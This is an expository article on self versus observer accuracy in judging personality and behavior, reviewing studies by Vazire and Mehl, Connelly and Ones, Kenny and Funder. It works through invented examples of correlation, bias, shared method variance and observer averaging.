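# Self versus observer accuracy in predicting a person's behavior and traits

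## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Psychologists who study self-knowledge ask whether people judge their own habits and character more accurately than others judge them. Researchers usually ask a person to describe herself or predict what she will do, and ask friends, relatives or strangers to make the same judgments about her. They then check both sets of judgments against something that neither side supplied, such as recordings of her day, a test score or the date on which she finished a piece of work. Neither side is always more accurate, and the result depends largely on the trait and the measure. Some of the disagreement in this literature arises because people use the word "accurate" in two senses.

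### What people assume

Most people expect individuals to predict their own behavior more accurately than observers do. The psychologists Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl measured the strength of this expectation in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008). They gave 61 residents of Austin, Texas, a list of 25 everyday behaviors, such as talking on the phone and crying. For each behavior, participants rated side by side, from 1 to 7, how accurately people predict how much they themselves do it and how accurately people predict how much others they know well do it.

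The average rating was higher for the self than for close others on all 25 behaviors, and the difference was statistically significant for every behavior except laughing (5.15 for the self, 5.11 for close others). Across the list, the difference was about one standard deviation (a Cohen's d of 0.99), which is very large for psychology. Participants rated the self above the midpoint of the scale for all 25 behaviors and close others below it for 18.

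Participants gave the self the largest advantage over observers for being alone (5.80 against 3.43), crying and reading. Apart from laughing, the advantage was smallest for being at work, singing and spending time with other people. Participants therefore seem to have based their judgments partly on whether anyone else would be there to see the behavior. But that can't fully explain their judgments, because talking one-on-one always has a witness, and they gave the self as large an advantage there as for commuting.

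The sample was small and consisted of people the research assistants knew. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that acquaintances of psychology students may have unusual faith in self-insight, and that the belief may be weaker in collectivistic cultures. Participants also rated people in general rather than specific individuals. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), a National Humanities Center essay, Vazire points out that someone who readily claims to know himself best is much less likely to say the same of his roommate. Most people can think of a friend who is unaware of his own most obvious characteristics.

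Researchers have often made the same assumption. Vazire and Mehl report that 70 percent of the studies involving personality assessment that one journal published in 2003 relied on self-reports alone. They also quote an anonymous reviewer who held that "the best criterion for a target's personality is his or her self-ratings". If the reviewer is right, self-ratings are correct by definition, and there is no way to test their accuracy. Vazire, in *Knowing Others and Being Known*, credits a 1994 paper by Willem Hofstee with persuading her otherwise. Hofstee argued that there are many reasons to expect other people's reports to be better than self-reports, which at least makes the question empirical.

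### Who judges whom, and against what

The *target* is the person whose traits or behavior someone is judging. An *observer* is anyone else who judges the target, whether a spouse or a stranger who has watched a few minutes of video. An *informant* is an observer who knows the target personally and rates him or her for a study. The *criterion* is the measure researchers use to check a rating or prediction. It has to be independent of both the target and the observer, because a criterion built from the target's own reports, for example, would favor the target.

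Raters of every kind usually answer nearly the same items. A target filling in UC San Diego's *Big Five Inventory-2-Short Form (BFI-2-S)* sees the words "I am someone who..." followed by a list of endings, starting with "Tends to be quiet", and writes a number to show how much he or she agrees with each. The matching item for an informant would be "She is someone who tends to be quiet", which a stranger could also answer after a short meeting. Informants are often reminded to describe the person's ordinary self, since a friend might otherwise rate last week's bad mood. The University of Oregon's *How Accurately Can You Describe Someone You Know?*, for instance, has raters describe someone as he or she "usually is in ordinary life", when things are going reasonably well.

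Changing "I" to "she" is harmless in an item about being quiet but less so in an item about worrying, because targets can draw on their own feelings, while informants have to infer them.

Many of the trait questionnaires in this field measure the *Big Five*, a set of broad dimensions that summarize many of the differences in how people think, feel and behave. With typical descriptions, they are:

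- extraversion (outgoing, sociable)
- agreeableness (compassionate, soft-hearted)
- conscientiousness (organized, reliable)
- emotional stability (relaxed, handles stress well)
- openness (original, comes up with new ideas)

Everyone has a position on each dimension, rather than belonging to a type. The dimensions' names vary between authors. Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017) uses "negative emotionality" for what older work calls neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, and "open-mindedness" for openness. It also divides each dimension into narrower traits, or facets. Conscientiousness, for example, includes organization, productiveness and responsibility. Because the dimensions are so broad, honest raters can disagree. A roommate who sees a man's unwashed dishes and a colleague who sees him meet every deadline may give him quite different scores for conscientiousness.

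Soto and John also explain why the original inventory used short phrases instead of single adjectives. Single adjectives are often ambiguous, and people rate them more consistently when a synonym or definition comes with them. This matters when comparing raters, because two people who read a word differently will disagree even if they have seen the same behavior.

### Traits, habits and single occasions

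"Knowing what someone is like" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one without the others.

People can disagree about someone's present traits without either side being wrong, because they may mean different things by the same word. Vazire gives the example of Laura, who says she is shy while her friends and family say she isn't. Vazire guesses that Laura likes company and talks a fair amount, but feels anxious while she does and worries about what people think of her. If so, Laura is using "shy" to describe how she feels, while her friends and family are using it to describe how she behaves.

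Typical behavior leaves less room for this, because someone can count how much of her waking time Laura spends talking or on the phone. Vazire and Mehl's questionnaire covers behavior of this kind. Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013), in *This Examined Life*, measure self-knowledge as the match between people's beliefs about how they typically behave and how they behave in audio recordings of their daily lives. Some room remains, though, because Vazire and Mehl had raters compare the target with "the average person", and a rater who knows the target perfectly can still be wrong about the average person.

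Another thing to predict is what someone will do on a given occasion, such as whether Laura will speak up at Thursday's meeting. Her traits and habits matter, but so do the agenda, her boss's mood and how well she slept. In research described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people forecast whether they would donate to charity, cooperate with another person in an experiment or vote in an upcoming election. Someone who knows her own habits very well might still do badly at forecasts like these, for example because she pictures the occasion wrongly.

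*Personality Reported*, a preprint by the psychologist Sergei Shchebetenko, makes a related distinction. "I was extraverted at the party" is a judgment about one episode. Starting conversations and approaching strangers across many parties is a regularity. "I am extraverted" is a general description, which may rest on that regularity but may also rest on a single vivid memory, on the people one compares oneself with, or on how desirable extraversion seems. The argument is conceptual, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. If it is right, a poor match between someone's trait rating and her recorded behavior is weaker evidence of self-ignorance than it looks, because the rating was never purely an estimate of behavior.

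### Two kinds of accuracy

Suppose five people each predict how many times they will go to the gym next month. A friend of all five also predicts how many times each of them will go, and the gym's entry records are the criterion. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Actual visits | Self-prediction | Observer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Chloe | 6 | 11 | 4 |
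| Dev | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Ella | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| **Average** | **6** | **11** | **6** |

*Rank-order accuracy* is how well the judgments sort people from low to high. Researchers measure it with a correlation between judgments and criterion, r, which is 1 when the two rise together in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. (Strictly, the ordinary correlation also reflects the spacing between people, as well as their order.) With x for a judgment, y for the criterion, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

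r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The self-predictions have r = 1.00. For the friend's predictions, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is √(10 × 40) = 20, so r = 0.10, which means the friend can barely tell which of the five go more often.

*Mean-level bias* is the average judgment minus the average criterion value, x̄ − ȳ. It is +5 visits for the self-predictions and zero for the observer's.

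Whether the self-predictions or the observer's are more accurate depends on what the gym's manager needs to know. To decide which of the five would get the most out of an annual pass, she should use the self-predictions. If she only wants to know how many visits to plan for, she should use the observer's predictions, which add up to 30, exactly the right total. The self-predictions add up to 55. Neither measure of accuracy can replace the other. The formula for r uses only each judgment's distance from the average judgment, so adding five visits to every prediction would not change the correlation.

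Scoring by the average size of the miss combines the two kinds of error. Every self-prediction is off by 5 and the observer is off by 2.8 on average, so the observer would win despite being nearly useless at telling Ana from Ella. The self-predictions are easier to correct, however. A manager who learns from last month's records that people overshoot by about five can subtract five from everyone's prediction, which in this example would make the forecasts perfect. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not fix the observer's predictions, because it would leave the predicted differences between people unchanged.

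In her National Humanities Center essay, Vazire distinguishes being right "in the absolute", such as correctly putting a roommate's IQ at 136, from being right in a relative sense. Friends and relatives in her research rated participants more favorably than participants rated themselves. But on qualities such as intelligence, the people they rated highest did score highest on objective measures, while the people who rated themselves highest did not.

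Researchers can tell whether predictions are too high or too low only if the predictions and the outcome are in the same units. Predictions of gym visits, votes or completion dates share units with the outcome, so researchers can calculate both this error and a correlation. A rating of 5 on a seven-point scale and a percentage of someone's waking day have no unit in common, so there is no fact about whether the 5 is too high, and a correlation is the natural measure. In their second study, Vazire and Mehl found close others as accurate as the self about daily behavior in this correlational sense.

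### What each side has to go on

People have an enormous amount of information about themselves, and *Personality Data*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, puts this first among the advantages of asking them. A target is present in every situation of his or her life, including those with no witnesses, and has thoughts, feelings, preferences and memories that others learn about only if the target shows or mentions them.

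Observers see the target's behavior from outside, including the facial expressions and tone of voice that the target mostly doesn't notice. They also tend to have less at stake in the judgment, although someone close to the target, such as a proud mother, can be biased too. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, trace the difficulty of knowing oneself to personal motives and to the architecture of the mind. On the second point, Vazire and Mehl cite research suggesting that access to one's own thoughts and intentions may lead one to construct false reasons for what one did. Another textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, includes the old idea that people learn what they are like partly as they learn about anybody else, by drawing conclusions from what they do. To the extent that this is true, the self is one more observer, who has seen a lot of the behavior but from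 an awkward angle.

*Privileged access* is a way of knowing facts about oneself that is unavailable to any outside observer. It is narrower than having more information. A companion who followed Laura everywhere for a year would close much of the gap in information, but would still have to infer her anxiety from her words and manner, whereas she feels it directly. Privileged access doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Laura might notice every time she feels nervous and still be wrong about whether she is more anxious than most people. Greater accuracy doesn't establish privileged access either, because a target who predicts better than every observer may just have seen more. Researchers now run the same comparison on language models, testing whether a model predicts its own responses better than a different model can.

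## What a self-view or an observer's view can be checked against

The gym's entry records made a good criterion because they directly measured the behavior everyone was predicting. No instrument directly measures a person's true level of a trait such as conscientiousness, so researchers testing ratings of it have to choose something measurable that should go along with it and treat that as the truth. They have used other people's ratings, behavior in a laboratory, people's own reports of their daily lives, audio recordings, and outcomes such as getting fired. The choice matters a great deal because self-ratings tend to do better against some of these criteria and observers' ratings against others.

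Vazire and Mehl want a criterion to be independent of both self-ratings and observer ratings, and to be based on a representative sample of the person's everyday behavior. They argue that every earlier study failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

### Agreement between judges

The easiest criterion to collect is another rating. David Kenny, a psychologist who studies how people perceive one another, says accuracy researchers have traditionally used self-ratings, so an observer counts as accurate if she describes the target as the target describes himself. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) note that "accuracy" in this field usually means agreement, either with the target or among several judges. Researchers rarely apply the "gold standard", which is predicting behavior.

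Agreement between raters is some evidence of accuracy. If a man's wife and his colleague both find him irritable, the simplest explanation is that both have seen him lose his temper. But self-ratings can't be the standard for testing how accurate self-ratings are, and using the average opinion of the man's friends as the standard favors observers, since another friend may share that group's misconceptions about him.

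Judges can also agree and all be wrong. In an example of Kenny's, strangers and relatives both see a man as aggressive because they apply the same stereotype of men, which may be false. Kenny (2021) also imagines someone who wrongly thinks he is athletic and dresses accordingly, so strangers infer from his clothes that he is. His rating and theirs match only because his mistaken belief led him to wear the clothes they judged him by.

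### Behavior in the laboratory

Researchers can rely less on opinions by watching what people do. Levesque and Kenny (1993), in *Accuracy of Behavioral Predictions at Zero Acquaintance*, put 80 women into groups of four strangers. Before interacting, the women rated each other's traits and predicted behaviors related to extraversion, such as how talkative each of the others would be. Each woman was then videotaped for five minutes with each of the other three, one at a time, and the researchers coded the behaviors from the tapes. Women whom the group expected to be talkative tended to talk more, whoever their partner was. But the women couldn't predict who would be especially talkative with them in particular.

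In their review, Vazire and Mehl discuss this study alongside two others. Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996) compared self-reports and informants' reports with coders' descriptions of how the targets behaved in the laboratory. John and Robins (1994) gave participants a group management task and compared their evaluations of themselves and their peers with psychologists' ratings of the same performances. The figures are the average correlations with the criterion that Vazire and Mehl report.

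| Study | Criterion | Observers | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolar and colleagues | Coded laboratory behavior | .44 | .28 |
| John and Robins | Psychologists' ratings of performance | .84 | .58 |
| Levesque and Kenny | Extraversion-related behavior with strangers | .65 | .39 |

Observers were more accurate in all three, and in Levesque and Kenny's study they were strangers. However, Kenny (2021) puts the observers' accuracy in that study at .56 instead of .65, which would narrow the gap but not close it. In John and Robins's study, the peers and the psychologists both watched each performance from the outside, and some of the peers' advantage may come from that shared viewpoint.

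Self-ratings are sometimes more accurate in the laboratory too. Spain, Eaton and Funder (2000) collected ratings of each participant's extraversion and neuroticism from the participant and from two informants who knew them well. They then videotaped each participant with a stranger of the opposite sex. Self-ratings predicted extraversion-related behavior on the tapes better than the informants' ratings did, but had no such advantage for neuroticism-related behavior. Vazire and Mehl's list of laboratory results omits this study. Its extraversion result is hard to reconcile with Levesque and Kenny's, since both studies looked at extraverted behavior with a stranger. The results may differ because Levesque and Kenny's observers predicted particular behaviors in the laboratory, while Spain and colleagues' informants rated general traits.

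Five minutes on camera is also an unrepresentative sample of a person's life. Vazire and Mehl point out that people in a laboratory may be trying to make a good impression or to do what they think the experimenter wants, and that the setting limits what they can do. They can't miss a deadline there, for example, or shout at their children. Coders also see only outward behavior. If Laura feels anxious in company but chats smoothly for five minutes, the coders will record her as relaxed, and her friends' view that she is relaxed will look more accurate than her own view.

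### Reports of daily life

Researchers have mostly studied ordinary life by asking people about their own. In a study by Spain and colleagues, participants wore a beeper for eight days and rated their positive and negative emotions when it went off, at four random times each day. Self-ratings of personality predicted these emotions consistently better than informants' ratings did. According to Vazire and Mehl, self-ratings had this advantage when extraversion was used to predict positive emotion and neuroticism to predict negative emotion.

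Vazire and Mehl describe a study by Shrauger and colleagues (1996) in which participants predicted events in their own lives, and people close to them predicted the same events. These included common behaviors such as playing cards, forgetting an appointment and telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later, the participants reported what had happened. Their own predictions matched these reports more accurately than the predictions of people close to them did.

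People's later reports of their own behavior cover far more of their lives than a laboratory session can, including events that nobody else saw. But the same person makes the prediction and later decides whether it came true. Someone who thinks he is funny will predict few failed jokes, and after six months he will probably remember few, so a friend who correctly predicted a dozen will look badly wrong. People do misreport their own behavior. Vazire and Mehl describe research by Gosling and colleagues (1998) in which participants' reports of their behavior in a laboratory task were accurate for telling a joke but not for interrupting others.

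*Shared method variance* is the part of a correlation that two measures owe to a common source or format instead of to the trait. A simple model shows how much it can matter. Let T be a person's true level of the trait, and suppose each measure equals T plus some error:

self-rating = T + e₁

informant's rating = T + e₂

self-reported criterion = T + e₃

T and each error have a variance of 1, so each measure has a variance of 2. The errors are unrelated to T and to each other, with one exception: e₁ and e₃ come from the same person and have a covariance of .5. Dividing each covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives:

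r(self, criterion) = (1 + .5) / √(2 × 2) = .75

r(informant, criterion) = 1 / √(2 × 2) = .50

Both ratings contain the same amount of error, and both correlate 1/√2, or about .71, with the trait itself. The self looks much more accurate only because the self-rating and the criterion share some of their error. If the researchers had asked the informant for the later report, with the same overlap in errors, the two figures would be reversed.

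The overlap can make the self look more accurate even when an informant knows the target better. If the informant's error variance falls to .5, her ratings correlate .82 with the trait, compared with .71 for the self-ratings. But her ratings correlate only .58 with the self-reported criterion, while the self-ratings still correlate .75 with it.

Researchers also can't detect the problem from the correlations alone. In the original example, the self-rating correlates .75 with the criterion, and the informant's rating correlates .50 with each of the other two measures. The same three correlations would appear if no errors overlapped and the self really were more accurate, with the self-rating correlating .87 with the trait and the informant's rating .58. This would require error variances of 1/3 for the self-rating and the criterion and 2 for the informant's rating. Vazire and Mehl therefore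 decline to draw strong conclusions from the results that favor the self.

The objection is weaker for the beeper ratings. The target feels her own emotions, so her answer about how cheerful she was at 3 p.m. on Tuesday would be a better criterion than an informant's guess. Some shared error probably remains, since a person who likes the high end of a rating scale may use it on both questionnaires, but there is much more reason to let the target supply the criterion for her emotions than for the events on Shrauger's list.

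Shchebetenko argues that when people are asked at random moments how talkative they are right now, each rating is still a judgment in trait terms. Thirty-two such ratings give a distribution of judgments, which may or may not match how much the person talked. He regards records of speaking turns or movements as more independent evidence, though not as perfectly neutral.

### Recordings and life outcomes

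Vazire and Mehl saw two possible explanations for the results for daily life. People might know more about their ordinary behavior than about their behavior in a laboratory, or their self-ratings might predict ordinary behavior well because every study of it had used self-reports as the criterion. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a record of daily life that the person being rated doesn't write.

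They used a pocket-sized audio recorder with a small lapel microphone to record the sounds around a person as she went about her day. They found that close others were as accurate as the self when checked against these recordings. They base the method on the *act frequency approach*, which treats what people do day after day as the core of what they are like. A recording isn't affected by opinions of the wearer, and it can capture talking, laughing and arguing where they normally happen. It misses anything silent, such as worrying, so it samples a part of life that observers can also hear. If a trait consists partly of feelings, even a perfect recording would leave some of it out.

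Life outcomes depend less on anyone's opinion, and people care about them for their own sake. Vazire and Mehl object that getting hired or divorced has many causes outside the person. When a factory closes, reliable and unreliable workers both lose their jobs, which lowers the correlation between reliability and keeping a job even if the ratings of reliability are perfect. Some outcomes also depend on an observer's judgment. A boss who fires a man for carelessness has made much the same judgment as a colleague who rates him careless, so the colleague has an advantage over the man himself in predicting the firing.

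Predicting an outcome also differs slightly from judging a trait correctly. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, compared how well self-ratings and others' ratings predict academic achievement and job performance, which Kenny (2021) classes as research on validity rather than, strictly, accuracy. The difference may not matter to an employer, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether people are wrong about themselves. A rating could predict job performance by picking up intelligence or a good reputation in addition to the trait it is supposed to measure.

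### Measurement error and the number of observers

Random error lowers correlations even when nobody is biased. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that is not random error, and it runs from 0 to 1. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Psychologists call this effect *attenuation*. In the example above, T accounted for half the variance of every measure, so each had a reliability of .5. The informant's rating and the criterion measured the same trait, so their true correlation was 1, and the attenuation formula gives 1 × √(.5 × .5) = .50, as before. The formula applies only when the measures' errors are unrelated, so it doesn't give the self's .75.

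An unreliable criterion therefore makes every judge look less accurate. Suppose one judge's ratings have a true correlation of .60 with the criterion and another's have .40, and all the ratings have a reliability of .80. If a brief laboratory session measures people's usual behavior with a reliability of .50, the observed correlations will be about .38 and .25. The difference between the judges shrinks from .20 to .13, which a small study could easily miss.

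Unreliable ratings cause a different problem, because researchers can average several observers but have only one self to ask. (They can ask the target twice, but she is likely to repeat her mistakes.) Kenny (2022), in *Interpersonal Perception*, counts this as one of the advantages that observers have. The *Spearman-Brown formula*, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r₁:

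reliability of the average = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

With ten raters and a single-rater reliability of .30, this is 3 / 3.7, or about .81. The next table shows how accuracy changes with the number of observers, assuming that one observer's ratings correlate .30 with some criterion. The correlations for averaged ratings come from the attenuation formula.

| Observers averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the criterion |
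|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | .30 |
| 2 | .46 | .37 |
| 3 | .56 | .41 |
| 5 | .68 | .45 |
| 10 | .81 | .49 |

Now suppose that the self-ratings correlate .40 with the same criterion. They are more accurate than a typical single observer's ratings, but slightly less accurate than the average of three observers' ratings and clearly less accurate than the average of ten. Averaging improves accuracy because the observers' separate errors partly cancel out, even though no observer has learned anything new about the target.

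A researcher who asks whether people know themselves better than a friend knows them should therefore compare the self with one friend. Kenny says a fair comparison requires adjusting the correlation for several observers down to the level of a single observer. An employer who can easily call three references is asking a different question and needs the figure for three.

The adjustment can be large. Kenny estimates that people's averaged first impressions correlate .35 with the truth, while one person's first impression correlates only .16. The attenuation formula gives the same drop. Kenny puts the agreement between two people's first impressions at about .20, and .35 × √.20 is about .16.

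The same arithmetic affects how to interpret Levesque and Kenny's result. Kenny's figure of .56 is for how the others in a woman's group *generally* saw her. If two strangers' impressions correlated .20, a single stranger's accuracy would have been about .56 × √.20, or .25, well below the self's .39. Starting from Vazire and Mehl's .65 gives .29. These estimates are rough because strangers agree more about extraversion than about most traits. But even starting from .65, strangers' impressions would have to correlate .36 for one stranger to do as well as the self. Levesque and Kenny's study is good evidence that a group of strangers can predict how much someone will talk better than that person can, but much weaker evidence that one stranger can.

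How a single informant would compare with the self in Kolar and colleagues' study depends on how many informants produced the .44, which Vazire and Mehl don't specify in their summary. If it came from averaging two informants who agreed with each other at .40, one informant would have scored about .37, which is still above the self's .28, but by less. In Spain and colleagues' study, correcting for the number of informants could only strengthen the result, because the self already predicted extraverted behavior better than two informants did.

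The Spearman-Brown formula treats whatever raters have in common as reliable information, including any false stereotype they all share. Averaging more raters' judgments reduces the errors specific to each rater but not the errors they share.

### Whether there is anything to be accurate about

Some psychologists have doubted that better measurement can solve these problems. Arie Kruglanski argued in 1989 that research on judging people always measures accuracy against another person's judgment. Even a behavioral measure depends on an observer who watched the tape. As Kenny summarizes Kruglanski's view, accuracy is a special kind of consensus in which researchers have chosen one of two sets of ratings as the standard. On this reading, John and Robins found only that participants agreed with psychologists more about their peers than about themselves.

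Human judgment enters at every stage, as Kruglanski says, but some criteria are less open to dispute than others. Rating how well someone managed a group takes a lot of judgment, whereas timing how long she spoke takes so little that two people with stopwatches will get nearly the same answer whatever they think of her. Shchebetenko makes a similar distinction, in which speaking turns and movements need the least interpretation. Seeing a man carry another person's bag on request and coding it as "assistance" takes more, and calling him compassionate goes further still because it describes his character.

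In 1955 Lee Cronbach showed that a single accuracy score can mix several things. Suppose someone rates Laura on twenty traits and researchers correlate the ratings with her scores on the criterion. A rater who has never met her could do quite well by describing a typical person, since most people are, for example, more honest than cruel. Cronbach called this *stereotype accuracy* and separated it from *differential accuracy*, which is knowing how people differ on particular traits. Kenny writes that the critique "killed accuracy research for a generation", partly because researchers felt accuracy had become too complicated to measure. He thinks it may have been too complicated then but no longer is.

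David Funder has a more practical reply to doubts about the criterion. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton), he checks whether judgments agree with one another and whether they can predict behavior. Either test can mislead by itself, since people can agree because of a stereotype, and a rating can predict an outcome for the wrong reason. A judgment that passes both is harder to explain away. If a man's sister and his coworker independently call him aggressive, and he then starts more arguments than other men do, a stereotype about men can't be the whole explanation, because it would apply equally to the other men.

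Kenny likewise reports a general recommendation to measure the truth in several ways. He cites Borkenau and colleagues (2004), who used observers' ratings, self-ratings and ratings by close friends. People establish most facts they can't observe directly this way, and none of the criteria has to be perfect. But they need to have different faults. Five questionnaires filled in by the same person may all share the same mistake, as the shared-method example illustrates.

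Funder's approach gives a reason to believe that some judgments of personality are accurate. It may not show whether the self or an observer is more accurate, because the answer often depends on the criterion. When the self predicts felt emotion better and informants predict some laboratory behavior better, one of the criteria might be faulty. Or both might be sound, and the trait might have an inner part that the self sees better and an outer part that informants see better.

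A third view is that a trait consists partly in how other people see the person. Charm is the easiest case, because being charming partly means that other people find you so. If everyone who meets a man finds him tedious, it makes little sense for him to insist that he is charming. Their shared opinion is evidence that he lacks charm, and it is also part of what lacking charm means.

Kenny's own theory extends something like this to personality in general, defining the personality component of an impression as the average of how all possible perceivers would rate all of a person's possible acts. He points out that this gives the self no special status as a perceiver and leaves out any "behaviors" to which only the self has access. Pooled observer ratings then estimate personality itself, and Laura's private anxiety doesn't count toward it unless it shows. This definition favors observers,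 much as the anonymous reviewer whom Vazire and Mehl quote favored the self by making self-ratings the best criterion.

Under the theory, the target's knowledge still has value because she has seen thousands of her own acts. Friends, family and coworkers can also see somewhat different versions of her. Kenny assumes that the self-view averages over all these settings. Partly for this reason, he sets the correlation between the personality component of self-perceptions and that of others' perceptions at .89 instead of 1. Because this number is an assumption of his model, it is not evidence of how well people know themselves.

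The reputational view is plausible for charm and for some of what people mean by "outgoing", but implausible for anxiety. A woman who lies awake worrying every night is anxious even if everyone she knows thinks she is calm. If she rated herself as anxious, a study that used her friends' pooled opinion as the criterion would wrongly count her rating as inaccurate.

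## How far observers agree with each other and with the person

Even careful friends may think a constant worrier is calm, either because they have never seen her worry or because they mistook her worry for something else. David Funder's *realistic accuracy model*, proposed in 1995, separates the points at which such a judgment can go wrong. It also helps explain why observers agree about some traits more than others.

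### From a cue to a judgment

As Connelly and Ones describe the model, an accurate judgment requires four steps. The target does something that expresses the trait (*relevance*), and the observer can perceive it (*availability*). The observer then notices it (*detection*) and interprets it correctly (*utilization*).

Suppose speaking to groups makes Laura very anxious, and her colleague Tom is rating her emotional stability. If Tom only ever has lunch with her, relevance fails, because nothing at lunch makes her anxious. If she rewrites her notes at home the night before a presentation, where her roommate can see her but Tom can't, availability fails. If her voice shakes during the presentation while Tom is answering emails, detection fails. If he hears her voice shake but decides she has a cold, utilization fails. In each case Tom will probably rate her as calmer than she is. Doing well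 at one step doesn't make up for failing at another, so however perceptive Tom is, he won't learn about her anxiety by having lunch with her.

*Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* proposes that strangers judged neuroticism so poorly in earlier studies because of low relevance, meaning that the situations in which strangers typically watch a target do too little to bring out the trait.

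W. W. Norton's chapter on self-knowledge applies the same steps to how people judge themselves. A person has to do and feel things that reveal what she is like, notice them and interpret them correctly. If Laura had avoided public speaking all her life, she might not know how anxious it makes her either.

In Funder's model, as W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up* summarizes it, accuracy can vary with the judge, the target, the trait and the information. Connelly and Ones focus on the trait and the information because researchers have had trouble measuring who is a good judge or an easy target. They expect observers to do best with traits that are visible and low in *evaluativeness*, which is how desirable or undesirable a trait is. Extraversion is visible and not very evaluative. Emotional stability and openness are harder to see because they consist largely of feelings and thoughts. Agreeableness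 is highly evaluative, so people may hide disagreeable behavior and leave observers with fewer honest cues.

### Agreement between observers

Connelly and Ones combined 263 samples covering more than 44,000 people in three meta-analyses. One covers *consensus*, the correlation between different observers' ratings of the same people. They estimated this correlation from 1,510 coefficients in 114 samples, and it ranged from .32 for openness and agreeableness to .43 for extraversion.

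Some of this disagreement arises because someone who rates the same friend twice gives somewhat different answers each time. For extraversion, two ratings by the same observer less than a year apart correlated about .85. Dividing .43 by .85 gives .51, which is Connelly and Ones's estimate of how well two observers would agree if each one's ratings didn't change from one time to the next. The table shows their estimates for all five traits, along with two kinds of *self-other agreement*, the correlation between self-ratings and observers' ratings.

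| Trait | Two observers | Self and one observer | Self and all possible observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .51 | .51 | .77 |
| Conscientiousness | .44 | .50 | .82 |
| Openness | .39 | .45 | .79 |
| Emotional stability | .40 | .43 | .72 |
| Agreeableness | .40 | .39 | .71 |

(In their text, Connelly and Ones give .45 for emotional stability and .43 for openness. The values here come from their table and fit the uncorrected correlations better.)

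Observers clearly agree to some extent, but one observer's opinion poorly predicts another's. Even the corrected figures are lower than those Connelly and Ones report for ratings of performance and abilities, where agreement between two raters is usually between .52 and .85.

When the observers are strangers, their agreement depends heavily on what researchers let them see. Strangers who watched and heard people behaving naturally agreed about extraversion at .59, while those who had only read something the person wrote, or had exchanged messages with them, agreed at .28. Strangers who had only text agreed about emotional stability at just .11. Openness can show in things like a taste for unusual music, which is easier to find on a playlist than in a short conversation. Strangers agreed about openness best (.52) after examining something like a person's bedroom, web page or ten favorite songs,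 and less well (.35) after watching the person do something.

### Agreement with the person

In another of the meta-analyses, Connelly and Ones examined agreement between self-ratings and observer ratings. They adjusted every result to the level of a single observer and corrected it for test-retest error in both ratings. The resulting correlations range from .39 for agreeableness to .51 for extraversion.

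They then made a different correction, for disagreement among observers, which raised the correlations to between .71 and .82. This correction treats whatever is peculiar to one observer as error, which averaging an unlimited number of observers would remove. For extraversion, one friend's rating correlates .51 with the self-rating, and two friends' ratings correlate .55 with each other, so the corrected correlation is .51/√.55, or about .69. Connelly and Ones's own calculation, which starts from the uncorrected figures, gives .70.

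The correction therefore treats everything on which observers differ as error. If Laura confides only in her sister, her sister's unusual rating counts as a mistake even though it is the best-informed one. The correction also doesn't remove misconceptions that all the observers share, and it depends on knowing how well observers of the right kind agree. For roommates' ratings of openness, it raises the correlation from .60 to 1.00. This would mean that a person's roommates, taken together, see exactly what the person sees, which is hard to believe. The estimate of agreement used in the correction came mostly from people in the same dorm or house, who agreed poorly with one another, and the lower the estimate, the more the correction raises the correlation.

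Connelly and Ones note that the correlations for the five traits look more alike after the correction. They infer that all five traits give observers enough cues, and that some are harder to judge mainly because observers miss or misread the cues. That's plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The correction raises the correlations, so the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks relative to their size, but in absolute terms it barely changes, from .12 to .11.

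The single-observer figures are the relevant ones for someone wondering whether to believe a friend. One observer agrees with the target about as well as two observers agree with each other, as one would expect if the target were just one more observer. This holds especially well among friends. Two friends agree about emotional stability at .45, and a friend and the target agree at .42. For openness the figures are .53 and .50, and for conscientiousness a friend agrees slightly better with the target than with another friend.

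John and Robins (1993) found an exception, according to *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* (Blatný, Koutná and colleagues, 2026). People agreed with their peers less than the peers agreed with one another on evaluative traits, but not on neutral ones. This would make sense if people distort their self-ratings mainly when a trait reflects well or badly on them. But Connelly and Ones's figures for friends don't show this pattern. Friends' agreement with the person they rated is .04 lower than their agreement with one another for both agreeableness, the most evaluative trait, and extraversion, the least.

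### Closeness and contact

Self-other agreement varies more with who the observer is than with the trait. These are Connelly and Ones's correlations between the self-rating and one observer's rating, corrected for test-retest error:

| Observer | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Openness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | .61 | .57 | .57 | .54 | .50 |
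| Friend | .51 | .51 | .50 | .42 | .39 |
| Someone who shares the target's home or dorm | .48 | .51 | .47 | .40 | .34 |
| Work colleague | .30 | .24 | .27 | .18 | .31 |
| Incidental acquaintance | .43 | .32 | .15 | .21 | .23 |
| Stranger | .27 | .18 | .16 | .10 | .12 |

On emotional stability, colleagues agree with the target only slightly more than strangers do, even though they typically see the target more often than friends do and, in these studies, had known the target for a median of two and a half years. People don't usually tell colleagues about their self-doubt, and Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters much more than frequency of contact.

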